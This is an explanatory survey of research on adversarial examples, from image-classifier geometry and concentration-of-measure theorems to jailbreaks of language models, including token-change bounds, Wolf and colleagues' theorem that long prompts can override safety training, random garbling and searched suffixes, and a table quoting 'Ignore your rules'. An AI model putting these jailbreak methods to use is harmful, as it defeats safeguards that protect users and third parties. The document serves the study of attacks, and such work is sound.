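An earlier version of the account, in Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), covers directions in which the data vary slightly. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one label to another. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the boundary has to separate the classes only where there are data, but extends far beyond them. It can tilt until it runs almost alongside the data and still separate the classes, so a short step off the data crosses it.

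Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no labels, however far it tilts. If the data vary a little in that direction, a few labels change. In one of their examples, the variance in the direction of the tilt is a millionth of the variance in the useful direction, and the boundary's tilt increases from 9 to 81 degrees. Only 0.2% of the data change label, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice, but the typical distance from an input to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

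Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. A classifier trained with too little regularization relies on directions in which the data barely vary to classify the last few training examples correctly. In the two-layer theorem, the harmful weights are instead random initial values that training left unchanged. Regularization helps in either case, so its success doesn't show which cause was responsible.

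They also argue that high dimension alone does no harm. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Haldar and colleagues, who conclude that needlessly high resolution makes a network more vulnerable. The results may differ because training uses the extra pixels differently in the two cases. A well-regularized linear classifier should put little unnecessary weight on them, whereas the cluster shifts that Haldar and colleagues assume give a network something to learn in every direction.

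### How much space surrounds the data

Codimension is the number of directions that lead off the data manifold, 990 in the linear example. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) uses it to explain why training near the data does not fix the problem. To withstand every change of length up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has few.

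The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for the worst inputs near each training example and trains the model to handle them correctly. At best, this secures a ball of radius ε around each example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the volume of the balls with the volume of the tube. For a flat k-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, with training examples on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet itself, they proved that

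$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \;\le\; \left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)^{k} \frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}},$$

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For a 10-dimensional sheet in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about one in a billion. Nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume is close to its outer surface, and each ball reaches that surface only directly above its own training example.

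The bound concerns only what such training guarantees, and a network may well classify points outside the balls correctly. To test this, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to tell apart two densely sampled concentric circles, and found that the networks became steadily easier to fool as they added empty dimensions. Adversarial training did not prevent this. When they used it on two parallel planes, attacks still needed smaller changes as the number of empty dimensions grew. But on the same planes, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, made no errors under attack, however many empty dimensions there were. Whether an attacker can exploit the empty dimensions therefore depends on how the classifier labels points away from its training data.

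They also measured the direction of the successful changes. In the plane, with one off-data direction, 88% of them were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. With 500 off-data directions, the share was 93%, but this is poor evidence because nearly every random direction in so many dimensions is also almost perpendicular to the circle. Images have so many dimensions that almost any change of pixels leads off the manifold, whether or not it causes an error.

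In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured in how many directions a small change to an image crosses a network's decision boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest step across the boundary, then for the shortest step at right angles to all earlier ones, until they had 50 steps. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and in an ordinarily trained network even the fiftieth step was too small to see. The boundary was also close in most directions sampled at random between the 50. Fifty is a small share of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space, but the result is evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets.

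In the same measurements, adversarial training pushed the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. The training method mattered much more than the network's design or its accuracy on ordinary test images. The changes in the boundary partly fit an earlier conjecture, in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. But Paiton and colleagues measured distance and flatness, and did not compare the boundary's angle with those directions.

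### What a network confidently recognizes

All of this work starts from the data and asks how far away the boundary is. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the other end. They ask which inputs a network would confidently call a cat, whether or not a photograph of a cat is anywhere near. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

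$$\text{PM}_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}$$

Here D is the number of values in an image, each between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c.

To sample the set, they fill an image with random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", returning any value that leaves the permitted range to its limit. They stop when the probability passes 0.9, and then repeat the process from fresh noise. Next, they estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

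$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly k. Directions with large variance dominate it: one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred with a variance of 1 give a ratio of only about 4.

The table gives the participation ratios. The CLIP model matches images to descriptions, so for it Salvatore and colleagues required a high similarity between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" instead of using the 0.9 threshold.

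| Network | Values per image | Natural images of one class | Images the network assigns to one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the standard classifier. That classifier labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but nearly everything in its "cat" set looks like noise to a person. For CLIP, the set of images matching a string of random letters was as large as the set matching a description of a bedroom.

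They infer that adversarial examples exist because these sets come close to everything. To show why dimension should matter, they model a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point and calculate its expected squared distance from another random point:

$$\text{expected squared distance} \;\approx\; \frac{D-d}{6} + h^2, \qquad h = \max\left(\sqrt{d/6} - R_{\text{eff}},\; 0\right)$$

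The difference between two random values in the range 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6, so each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the points are typically √(d/6) apart, and only h, the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius R_eff, counts. As d rises towards 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

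This model explains the direction of the effect much better than its size. The usual test on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each value by up to 8/255, so the total distance is at most 1.7, or about 3 when squared, which is far less than 50. Real networks are more fragile than the ellipsoid, since the squared distance Salvatore and colleagues measured in them drops towards zero for the sets with the most dimensions.

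The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks that other groups had trained to withstand attacks to varying degrees. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly when an attacker can make those small changes. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that had fewer dimensions and were further from random images. The squared distance rose to about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions. The relationship between dimension and robustness also held on ImageNet.

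The perceptual manifolds of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions per class, roughly 25 times the figure for natural images. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, so a network can become considerably more robust while its manifolds stay very high-dimensional. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, a few classes had only 80 to 140 dimensions, and samples from them began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

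The trend is a correlation. Nobody reduced the dimension directly and then checked whether robustness improved, and adversarial training could produce both changes independently. The sampling method may also account for part of the trend. Noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as the network's confidence is high. In a fragile network, that happens after a very short step, so the samples are still mostly noise and have its high dimension. A high participation ratio therefore partly reflects how short the step was.

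A high ratio also doesn't mean that the set fills most of the space, because the ratio measures how many directions the samples spread into, not how much volume they occupy. These caveats affect the stronger conclusion that robustness requires a lower dimension, but not the finding that a standard network confidently assigns vast numbers of noise images to every class.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

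Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples occur only off the manifold by searching for them on it. They made images whose manifold they knew exactly by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Any setting of these transformations gives a genuine letter, so a search over the settings stays on the manifold. For photographs of faces and standard sets of handwritten characters and clothing, they trained a separate model to approximate the manifold and searched within that approximation.

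Ordinary attacks, which could change any pixel, left the manifold almost at right angles. Nearly any pixel change would do the same, which makes the search restricted to the manifold more informative. That search also found images that the network got wrong, though with considerably more difficulty, and they looked like sensible variations, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already found such errors on an artificial data set of points on spheres and linked them to the network's ordinary error rate.

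So an input can fool a network without leaving the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on sets of between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, the networks made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images, and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the error rate. They therefore regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalization errors that an attacker has searched for. More data hardly changed the success rate of unrestricted attacks unless the researchers used adversarial training.

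The data-manifold account can explain why accuracy improves for years while the off-manifold weakness remains, since more data of the same kind teach a network more about the manifold but little about the space around it. The account is not a complete theory of adversarial examples. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) treats it as one family of explanations among several, and a rival view is that some of these changes carry real information about the label. Salvatore and colleagues argue that their version avoids the objection, because a set that comes close to every image can be reached by steps on the manifold as well as off it.

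### What carries over to text

An attacker can change an image by any amount in any direction, but can change text only by swapping tokens, and following the gradient usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any token. This fits the trouble Carlini and colleagues had in searching over text.

Unlike an attacker altering an image, an attacker using text doesn't need to stay close to the original input. An altered image of a panda must still look like a panda, or the attack proves nothing. But a user who wants a forbidden answer can add twenty tokens of any kind, as long as the model still understands the request. The theorems about how small a change can fool a network are therefore of limited use for chatbots. The attack depends instead on whether a search can find inputs that override the model's default behavior.

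A modified version of the argument about frozen weights may apply to language models. Each layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a table of weights. Under plain gradient descent, every update to that table is a sum of terms built from the layer's inputs on the training examples. If safety training never produces internal activity in some direction, the weights for that direction keep their values from pretraining. Those values are far from random, because pretraining taught the model to continue all kinds of text, including harmful text. An unusual string that pushed internal activity in such a direction would then make the model behave more like it did before it learned to refuse.

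None of the experiments above tested this hypothesis. Post-training on millions of prompts probably leaves few directions completely untouched. The optimizers that most developers use also rescale the update to each weight separately, so the algebra no longer holds exactly. Tanay and Griffin's version seems the closer analogy. In it, safety training produces a little activity in a direction, but too little to fix the boundary there.

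Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences make that token highly probable. This is a conjecture, as they did not sample such sequences or measure their dimension. Their experiment on CLIP with random letters does not test it, because the letters were the description to match and the search altered an image rather than text.

The results for garbled requests suggest that text can get past safety training largely by being unlike the training data, without anyone choosing the direction of the change. In the linear example, a random step is about thirty times weaker than one aimed at the frozen weights. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, however, random garbling worked far more often than optimized suffixes did. Garbling changes far more of the input than an invisible change to an image does, and the attacker could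 try many versions.

If the findings of Stutz and colleagues also hold for chatbots, the two kinds of failure should respond differently to more safety data. A harmful request in the past tense is ordinary language that safety training happened to miss, like a letter at an unfamiliar angle. Adding examples of such requests should fix the failure, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it did. More examples of ordinary requests should help much less against nonsense strings, because the model learns almost nothing about such inputs from them.

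## Does high dimension make such inputs unavoidable?

According to the data-manifold account, such inputs exist because training leaves a network's behaviour unsettled away from the data. A second explanation is that they result from the high dimension of the input space. The inputs on which a model behaves wrongly form its error set. Several theorems imply that, under certain conditions, nearly every input lies close to this set, however the developer trained the model. These theorems rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability.

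### A polar cap that reaches the equator

Suppose a model errs on 1% of a sphere's surface, and the errors form a cap around the north pole. On an ordinary globe, the edge of the cap lies at a latitude of 78.5 degrees, a long way from most of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the edge lies at 2.4 degrees, almost on the equator.

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. With n coordinates sharing this total, each is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.018 here. A random point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, and it roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.018. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, and a cap has to reach into that band to cover even 1% of the surface. Its edge lies at the height that only 1% of points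 exceed:

$$h \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.99)}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2.33}{55.4} \approx 0.042$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Every point in the northern hemisphere is within about 0.042 of the cap, and 99% of the whole sphere is within 0.084 of it. By contrast, the median distance between two random points is exactly √2 (about 1.41), as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, and in high dimensions nearly all pairs are close to the median.

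If errors cover 1% of the sphere, at least half of all points lie within about 0.042 of an error, whatever shape the error set takes. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it among all sets of the same area. A model that scattered its errors in small patches would therefore put more of the sphere close to an error.

For sets that cover at least half of the sphere, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use an explicit bound. The share of points within a distance ε, measured along the surface, is at least

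$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is all but about one point in seven million.

### What the theorems assume

Four papers from 2018 apply this geometry to classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues studied spheres, and Shafahi and colleagues studied both spheres and the cube that contains every possible image. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covers images from a generator, a function that turns random numbers into pictures. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers concentrated spaces in general.

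| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over a sphere | It errs on a fixed share of points | The average distance to an error shrinks like 1/√n |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator with many random inputs | No class has more than half of the images | A step that is short compared with the image changes most labels |
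| Shafahi and colleagues | Points in a cube, with a limit on each class's density | The class in question gets at most half of the cube | Most points are misclassified or change label within a step whose length does not grow with n |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | It errs on a fixed share of inputs | A small change turns nearly every input into an error |

Gilmer and colleagues tested their theorem by training networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found mistakes, on average 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Under the theorem, if a network errs on one point in ten million, the average distance to the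 nearest mistake is at most about 0.23.

On a sphere, the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as a classifier becomes more accurate. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling that distance from 0.042 to 0.084 requires cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. However, the theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, and one simple network became perfect with unlimited training data.

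The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies even to perfect classifiers, because it counts any change of label. The generator receives d random numbers from a normal distribution, and a change of length t in those numbers changes the image by at most L·t. The share of images that change label within a distance η is then at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For η = 2L, this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has length about √d, so a step of 2L is short by comparison when d is large and L is not. People classify images too, so the same bound would apply to them. Fawzi and colleagues infer that if people withstand small changes to images, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

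They also prove two results that bear on the manifold account. The first is that if a classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, an attacker who leaves the manifold needs a step at least half as long as one who stays on it. Most of the extra weakness off the manifold is therefore avoidable in principle. The second, on transfer, is that if two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, then for most images a single short step changes the label that both give.

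For the cube, the probability that a random member of a class is misclassified or changes label within a distance ε is at least

$$1 - U\, \frac{e^{-\pi \varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, which corrects an error in the original exponent. U is the highest density of the class, and it equals 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. For such a class, in any number of dimensions, at least 99% of points are misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a point with a different label. By comparison, two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are typically 23 apart.

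The guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose a class fills a smaller cube with sides half as long. Its density is then 2^3072, about 10^925, and the formula guarantees nothing for steps shorter than about 26, which is more than the distance between two random points.

The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues has a short proof. In a concentrated space, nearly every input is close to any set that contains at least half of all inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are errors. If at least half of all inputs were far from every error, the errors would all be far from that half, but 1% is too many to be exceptions. So more than half of all inputs are close to an error. Nearly every input is close to one of these, and therefore close to an error itself. The proof doesn't depend on the inputs being images. For nearly any input with n independent parts, changing roughly √n of them is enough to produce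 an error.

### Counting token changes

For text, the natural measure of distance is the number of tokens an attacker changes. Suppose a prompt consists of n independent random tokens and the error set has probability p. Let f(x) be the smallest number of token changes that moves a prompt x into the error set. Changing one token changes f by at most 1.

McDiarmid's inequality applies to functions of this kind. If μ is the average of f, then for any t > 0

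$$P(f \le \mu - t) \le e^{-2t^2/n}, \qquad P(f \ge \mu + t) \le e^{-2t^2/n}.$$

On the error set f is 0, which is μ below the average. Setting t = μ in the left-hand inequality gives

$$p \le e^{-2\mu^2/n}, \quad \text{so} \quad \mu \le \sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2} \ln \tfrac{1}{p}} .$$

The average prompt is therefore not far from the error set. The right-hand inequality shows that few prompts are much further away than the average. To leave out only a fraction d of prompts, choose t so that e^(−2t²/n) = d. Adding this t to the bound on μ gives, for all but a fraction d of prompts,

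$$f(x) \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} \left( \sqrt{\ln \frac{1}{p}} + \sqrt{\ln \frac{1}{d}} \right).$$

Shafahi and colleagues prove an equivalent bound for attacks that change a limited number of pixels. The table shows this bound for all but 1% of prompts, when the error set has a probability of one in a million.

| Tokens in the prompt | Changes that are enough | Share of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 19 | 93% |
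| 1,000 | about 131 | 13% |
| 100,000 | about 1,310 | 1.3% |

The bound does not depend on vocabulary size. It grows with the square root of the prompt's length, so it is almost uninformative for a prompt of twenty tokens but strong for one as long as a book.

A simple error set, the counterpart of the polar cap, shows how close the bound can be to the number of changes actually needed. Divide the vocabulary into two equally probable halves, and suppose a model errs when more than 575 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens come from the first half. This happens in about one random prompt in a million. A typical prompt has 500 such tokens and needs about 75 changes to cause an error, and 99% of prompts need no more than about 112.

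The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but in real text each word depends heavily on the others, so the calculation illustrates concentration and does not bound any real model. Dependence can remove the effect entirely. Suppose that half of all prompts were in English and half in Zulu, and that a model erred on all the Zulu ones. The error set would have a probability of 50%, yet an attacker would have to change nearly every token of an English prompt to reach it. The bound also allows the attacker to change any part of the prompt, and changing 131 tokens, or about 500 characters, could replace the original request with a different one.

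Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, proved a version for dependent sequences, but their attacker intervenes while the sequence is still growing. A random process produces n items one after another, and the attacker may overwrite an item as soon as it appears. The process then continues from the altered sequence. To reach a set of original probability p with probability 1 − d, the attacker needs a number of overwrites of the order of

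$$\sqrt{n \ln \frac{1}{p\,d}} .$$

In the Zulu example, overwriting the first few words might be enough, since the rest would follow in the same language. A language model writing a reply is a process of this kind, so the theorem covers an attacker who can overwrite scattered tokens of the reply as the model writes it. Most users cannot do that, but services that let users write the start of the reply, as in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, give them a limited form of this ability.

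### Do real data meet the assumptions?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reverse the argument. They start from the fact that people recognize images robustly, which means robust classifiers exist, and ask what this implies about the data. The safe part of the region that a classifier labels "cat" is what remains after removing everything within a distance ε of the region's edge. In high dimensions, the safe part is tiny. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and ε is 0.1, the safe part is a ball of radius 0.9, with less than one part in 10^140 of the region's volume. If the classifier is robust, nearly all cat images must lie in the safe part.

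Pal and colleagues prove in this way that a robust classifier can exist only if the data of at least one class occupy an exponentially small volume. They call such data "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a property that has nearly the opposite effect on robustness.

Being localized does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could share the same small region. But if the regions are also at least 2ε apart, except for a small overlap, a robust classifier exists. It labels everything within ε of the cat region "cat" and does the same for the other classes.

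One of Pal and colleagues' examples is on the sphere. The first class clusters around a point, with distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut at a distance of 0.1 separates them. An attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across the cut and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second. This is compatible with Shafahi and colleagues' earlier theorem, which assumes that the data are spread out and guarantees nothing here because the density of the first class has no upper limit. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, which does not mean that anyone can train one.

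Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that dimension was the main cause. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the step needed to fool every possible classifier grows in exact proportion to the length of the image. Raising the resolution this way therefore doesn't make the digits fundamentally easier to attack, although ordinarily trained networks did become easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin saw no such effect with a linear classifier. CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about as many values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, were much easier to attack than those digits, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images within each class.

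High dimension also leaves most of the vulnerability measured on real images unexplained. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Fawzi and colleagues estimated that, under their assumptions, a step of at most 10% of an image's length changes the label of a quarter of the images for any CIFAR-10 classifier. The necessary step was about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, which is 500 and 50 times shorter than that limit.

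Fawzi and colleagues based their estimate on artificial images from a generator. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, used real images instead. For a given error rate, they searched for the error set that puts the fewest images within an attacker's reach. Nobody can search all possible sets, so they searched families of simple shapes, such as everything outside a collection of boxes. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of images and the complexity of the shapes increase together. In most of their tests, the best robustly trained networks were much more vulnerable than concentration required. This shows that a better error set exists, but a training method might still be unable to produce a network that has it.

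### Resolution and targeted attacks

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined whether the theorems become more relevant as images get larger. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. They shrank each picture to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size, some with defences and some without.

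To measure how localized the classes were, they fitted a box around the images of each class at somewhat lower resolutions. At 96 by 96 pixels, an image has n = 27,648 values, and the average class of seeds had a volume of about e^(−2.91n). For a class this small, the cube theorem guarantees nothing unless the mean squared change per value exceeds 2.91/π, or about 0.93. Turning a black image white is a mean squared change of 1, while typical attacks need 0.0001 or less.

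Most of the images used to fit the boxes were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, which may have made the boxes too small. But the exponent would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to show that such inputs are unavoidable. The classes also became more localized as resolution increased, which should favour robust classifiers.

The networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the images got larger. From the smallest image size to the largest, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for generated pictures. This measure averages over all the values in an image, and the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. The total length of the change therefore grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, while the length of the images grew by a factor of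 about 6.

The size of a network's input cannot fully explain the trend. The networks built on CLIP resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, yet fooling the undefended version on the seeds took a tenth as much distortion at the highest image resolution as at the lowest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

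They also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. This is closer to attacks on chatbots, where the attacker wants the model to comply with a request, and a garbled or irrelevant reply is useless. For the cube, they proved that if every label covers at least a share V of the space, aiming at a particular label adds only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi} \ln \frac{1}{V}}$$

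to the necessary distance. If V is one in a thousand, that is about 1.5, in any number of dimensions. The theorem again assumes a limit on density that real images do not respect, but the experiments agreed with it in one respect, that control over the outcome was cheap. On average, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, or roughly 1.5 to 2 times the distance.

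### Existence, nearness and search

People who call adversarial examples inevitable may mean that bad inputs exist, that they lie near ordinary inputs, or that a search can find them. The theorems give little support to the first claim because they mostly assume it. Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al. start from an error set of a given probability, and the theorems for perfect classifiers require only that the classifier use more than one label. The evidence that a chatbot has bad inputs comes from experiments, and any successful attack confirms it.

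The theorems prove that such inputs lie close to ordinary ones, under assumptions that real images violate and that text violates at least as plainly. This closeness matters little to a user who wants a forbidden answer and can type anything, but it matters more to a third party who controls a small part of a long input, such as one email among many. But the token bound assumes the attacker can choose which tokens to change anywhere in the input, while the sender of an email can choose only the words of that email.

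A nearby error may exist but be too hard to compute, and Shafahi and colleagues list this as one way a classifier might escape attack. Etesami and colleagues ruled this out for inputs with independent parts. Their algorithm works through the input from start to finish. At each position, it estimates how much a change would raise the chance of ending in the error set, and makes the change if the gain is large enough. Its running time is polynomial in n, 1/p and 1/d.

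The algorithm has to choose each test based on earlier results. Etesami and colleagues proved that a search that fixes all its tests in advance can need exponentially many, and that an efficient search must also test inputs far from the original. Because of the factor of 1/p, the search can reach an error set with a probability of one in a million, but not one with a probability of 10^−76. The gradient-guided searches used on chatbots have no comparable guarantee, although they can use information about the model's weights that this algorithm does not use.

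Some attacks, such as the random garbling that Hu and colleagues tested, need no guidance. If every request were equally vulnerable, their success rates of 98% and 99% within 1,000 tries would mean that each garbled version had about a 0.4% to 0.5% chance of succeeding. An attacker can find errors that common by trying a few hundred versions, so high-dimensional geometry isn't needed to put them within reach.

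## What has been proved about prompts and language models?

The theorems about high dimension treat a prompt as a point in space. Other theorems rely on a property specific to language models: a model assigns a probability to every piece of text. On this view, a prompt is evidence about the kind of text the model is continuing, and enough evidence can outweigh a strong default.

### A model as a mixture

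Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a model's distribution over text as a weighted sum of two others:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

P₋ is the ill-behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one. The model behaves as if it picked one of them at random, P₋ with probability α, and used it to generate the whole document. The weight α applies before the model has read any prompt, and safety training should make it small.

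Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The ill-behaved component's average score must be at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. The last quantity, β, measures how easy it is to tell the components apart. For sentences generated by the ill-behaved component, the logarithm of the ratio of a sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must exceed β on average, however many sentences came before.

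Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right).$$

The proof starts from Bayes' theorem. If w is the weight of the ill-behaved component after the model has read a prompt s, then

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

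The last term is a sum with one entry per sentence. If the prompt is sampled from the ill-behaved component, each entry averages more than β, so the total for n sentences averages more than nβ. At least one prompt must have a total at or above that average. After that prompt, the model's score differs from the ill-behaved component's by at most (2/α)e^(−nβ), which is ε/2 for the length given above.

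Suppose α is one in a million and ε is 0.1. The three logarithms are 13.8, 2.3 and 1.4, which add up to 17.5. A prompt of 18 sentences is enough if β is 1, and four if β is 5. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only 6.9 to the total, which means seven more sentences when β is 1.

For the Llama models they tested, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, but the formula still gives a prompt of only two to seven sentences. Some common defences lengthen the prompt without removing the guarantee. If the developer generates 1,000 replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs 6.9/β more sentences. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more to offset them.

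### Prompts that need no search

The prompts in this proof are sampled from the ill-behaved component, so they consist of ordinary sentences if that component generates ordinary sentences. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most samples succeed if they are long enough and the evidence doesn't vary too much from one sample to the next. With the values they measured for one behaviour in Llama 2, a prompt of six sampled sentences would succeed at least 90% of the time.

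The theorem therefore predicts that long passages of natural text can override a default, and gibberish has no special role in it. A meaningless string is very improbable under both components, so the ratio of the two probabilities could favour either one.

Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model. Wolf and colleagues made a substitute by training a copy of Llama 2 on disagreeable statements, then prompted the original chat model with sentences sampled from the copy. The chat model stopped behaving agreeably after about three sentences, close to the length that their fitted values of α and β implied. A standard prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

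The result depended on how the sentences were separated, however. That experiment used the markers that begin and end a user's turn. With plain line breaks instead, the chat model resisted well enough for the researchers to use it as their example of the well-behaved component. The two models' predictions stayed far apart as the prompt grew. They could not stay far apart indefinitely if the chat model contained the disagreeable copy as a component of any fixed weight.

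One possible reason is that chat models learn to answer hostile users politely, so hostile text from a user is weak evidence about how the model itself will write. This would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that a passage leaning towards compliance worked much better at the start of the model's reply than in the user's message.

### Why a short command can fail

The same calculation can show how a model's default refusal could withstand a command but fail against a string found by search. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The model starts with a one in a million chance of complying with a harmful request, so its log odds are −13.8, and each addition to the prompt raises or lowers them.

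| What the user adds to the request | Evidence for complying | New log odds | Chance that the model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −13.8 | One in a million |
| "Ignore your rules" | −2 | −15.8 | One in 7 million |
| Twenty natural sentences at +1 each | +20 | +6.2 | 99.8% |
| Twenty searched tokens at +1 each | +20 | +6.2 | 99.8% |

A command such as "ignore your rules" makes compliance less likely because of what usually follows it in training. In a pretrained model, the command might slightly raise the probability that someone breaks the rules in the text that follows. But if safety training repeatedly pairs such commands with refusals, they make a refusal more likely. A string found by search has not been paired with refusals in this way, and the search chooses its tokens by how much they raise the probability of compliance, regardless of what they mean.

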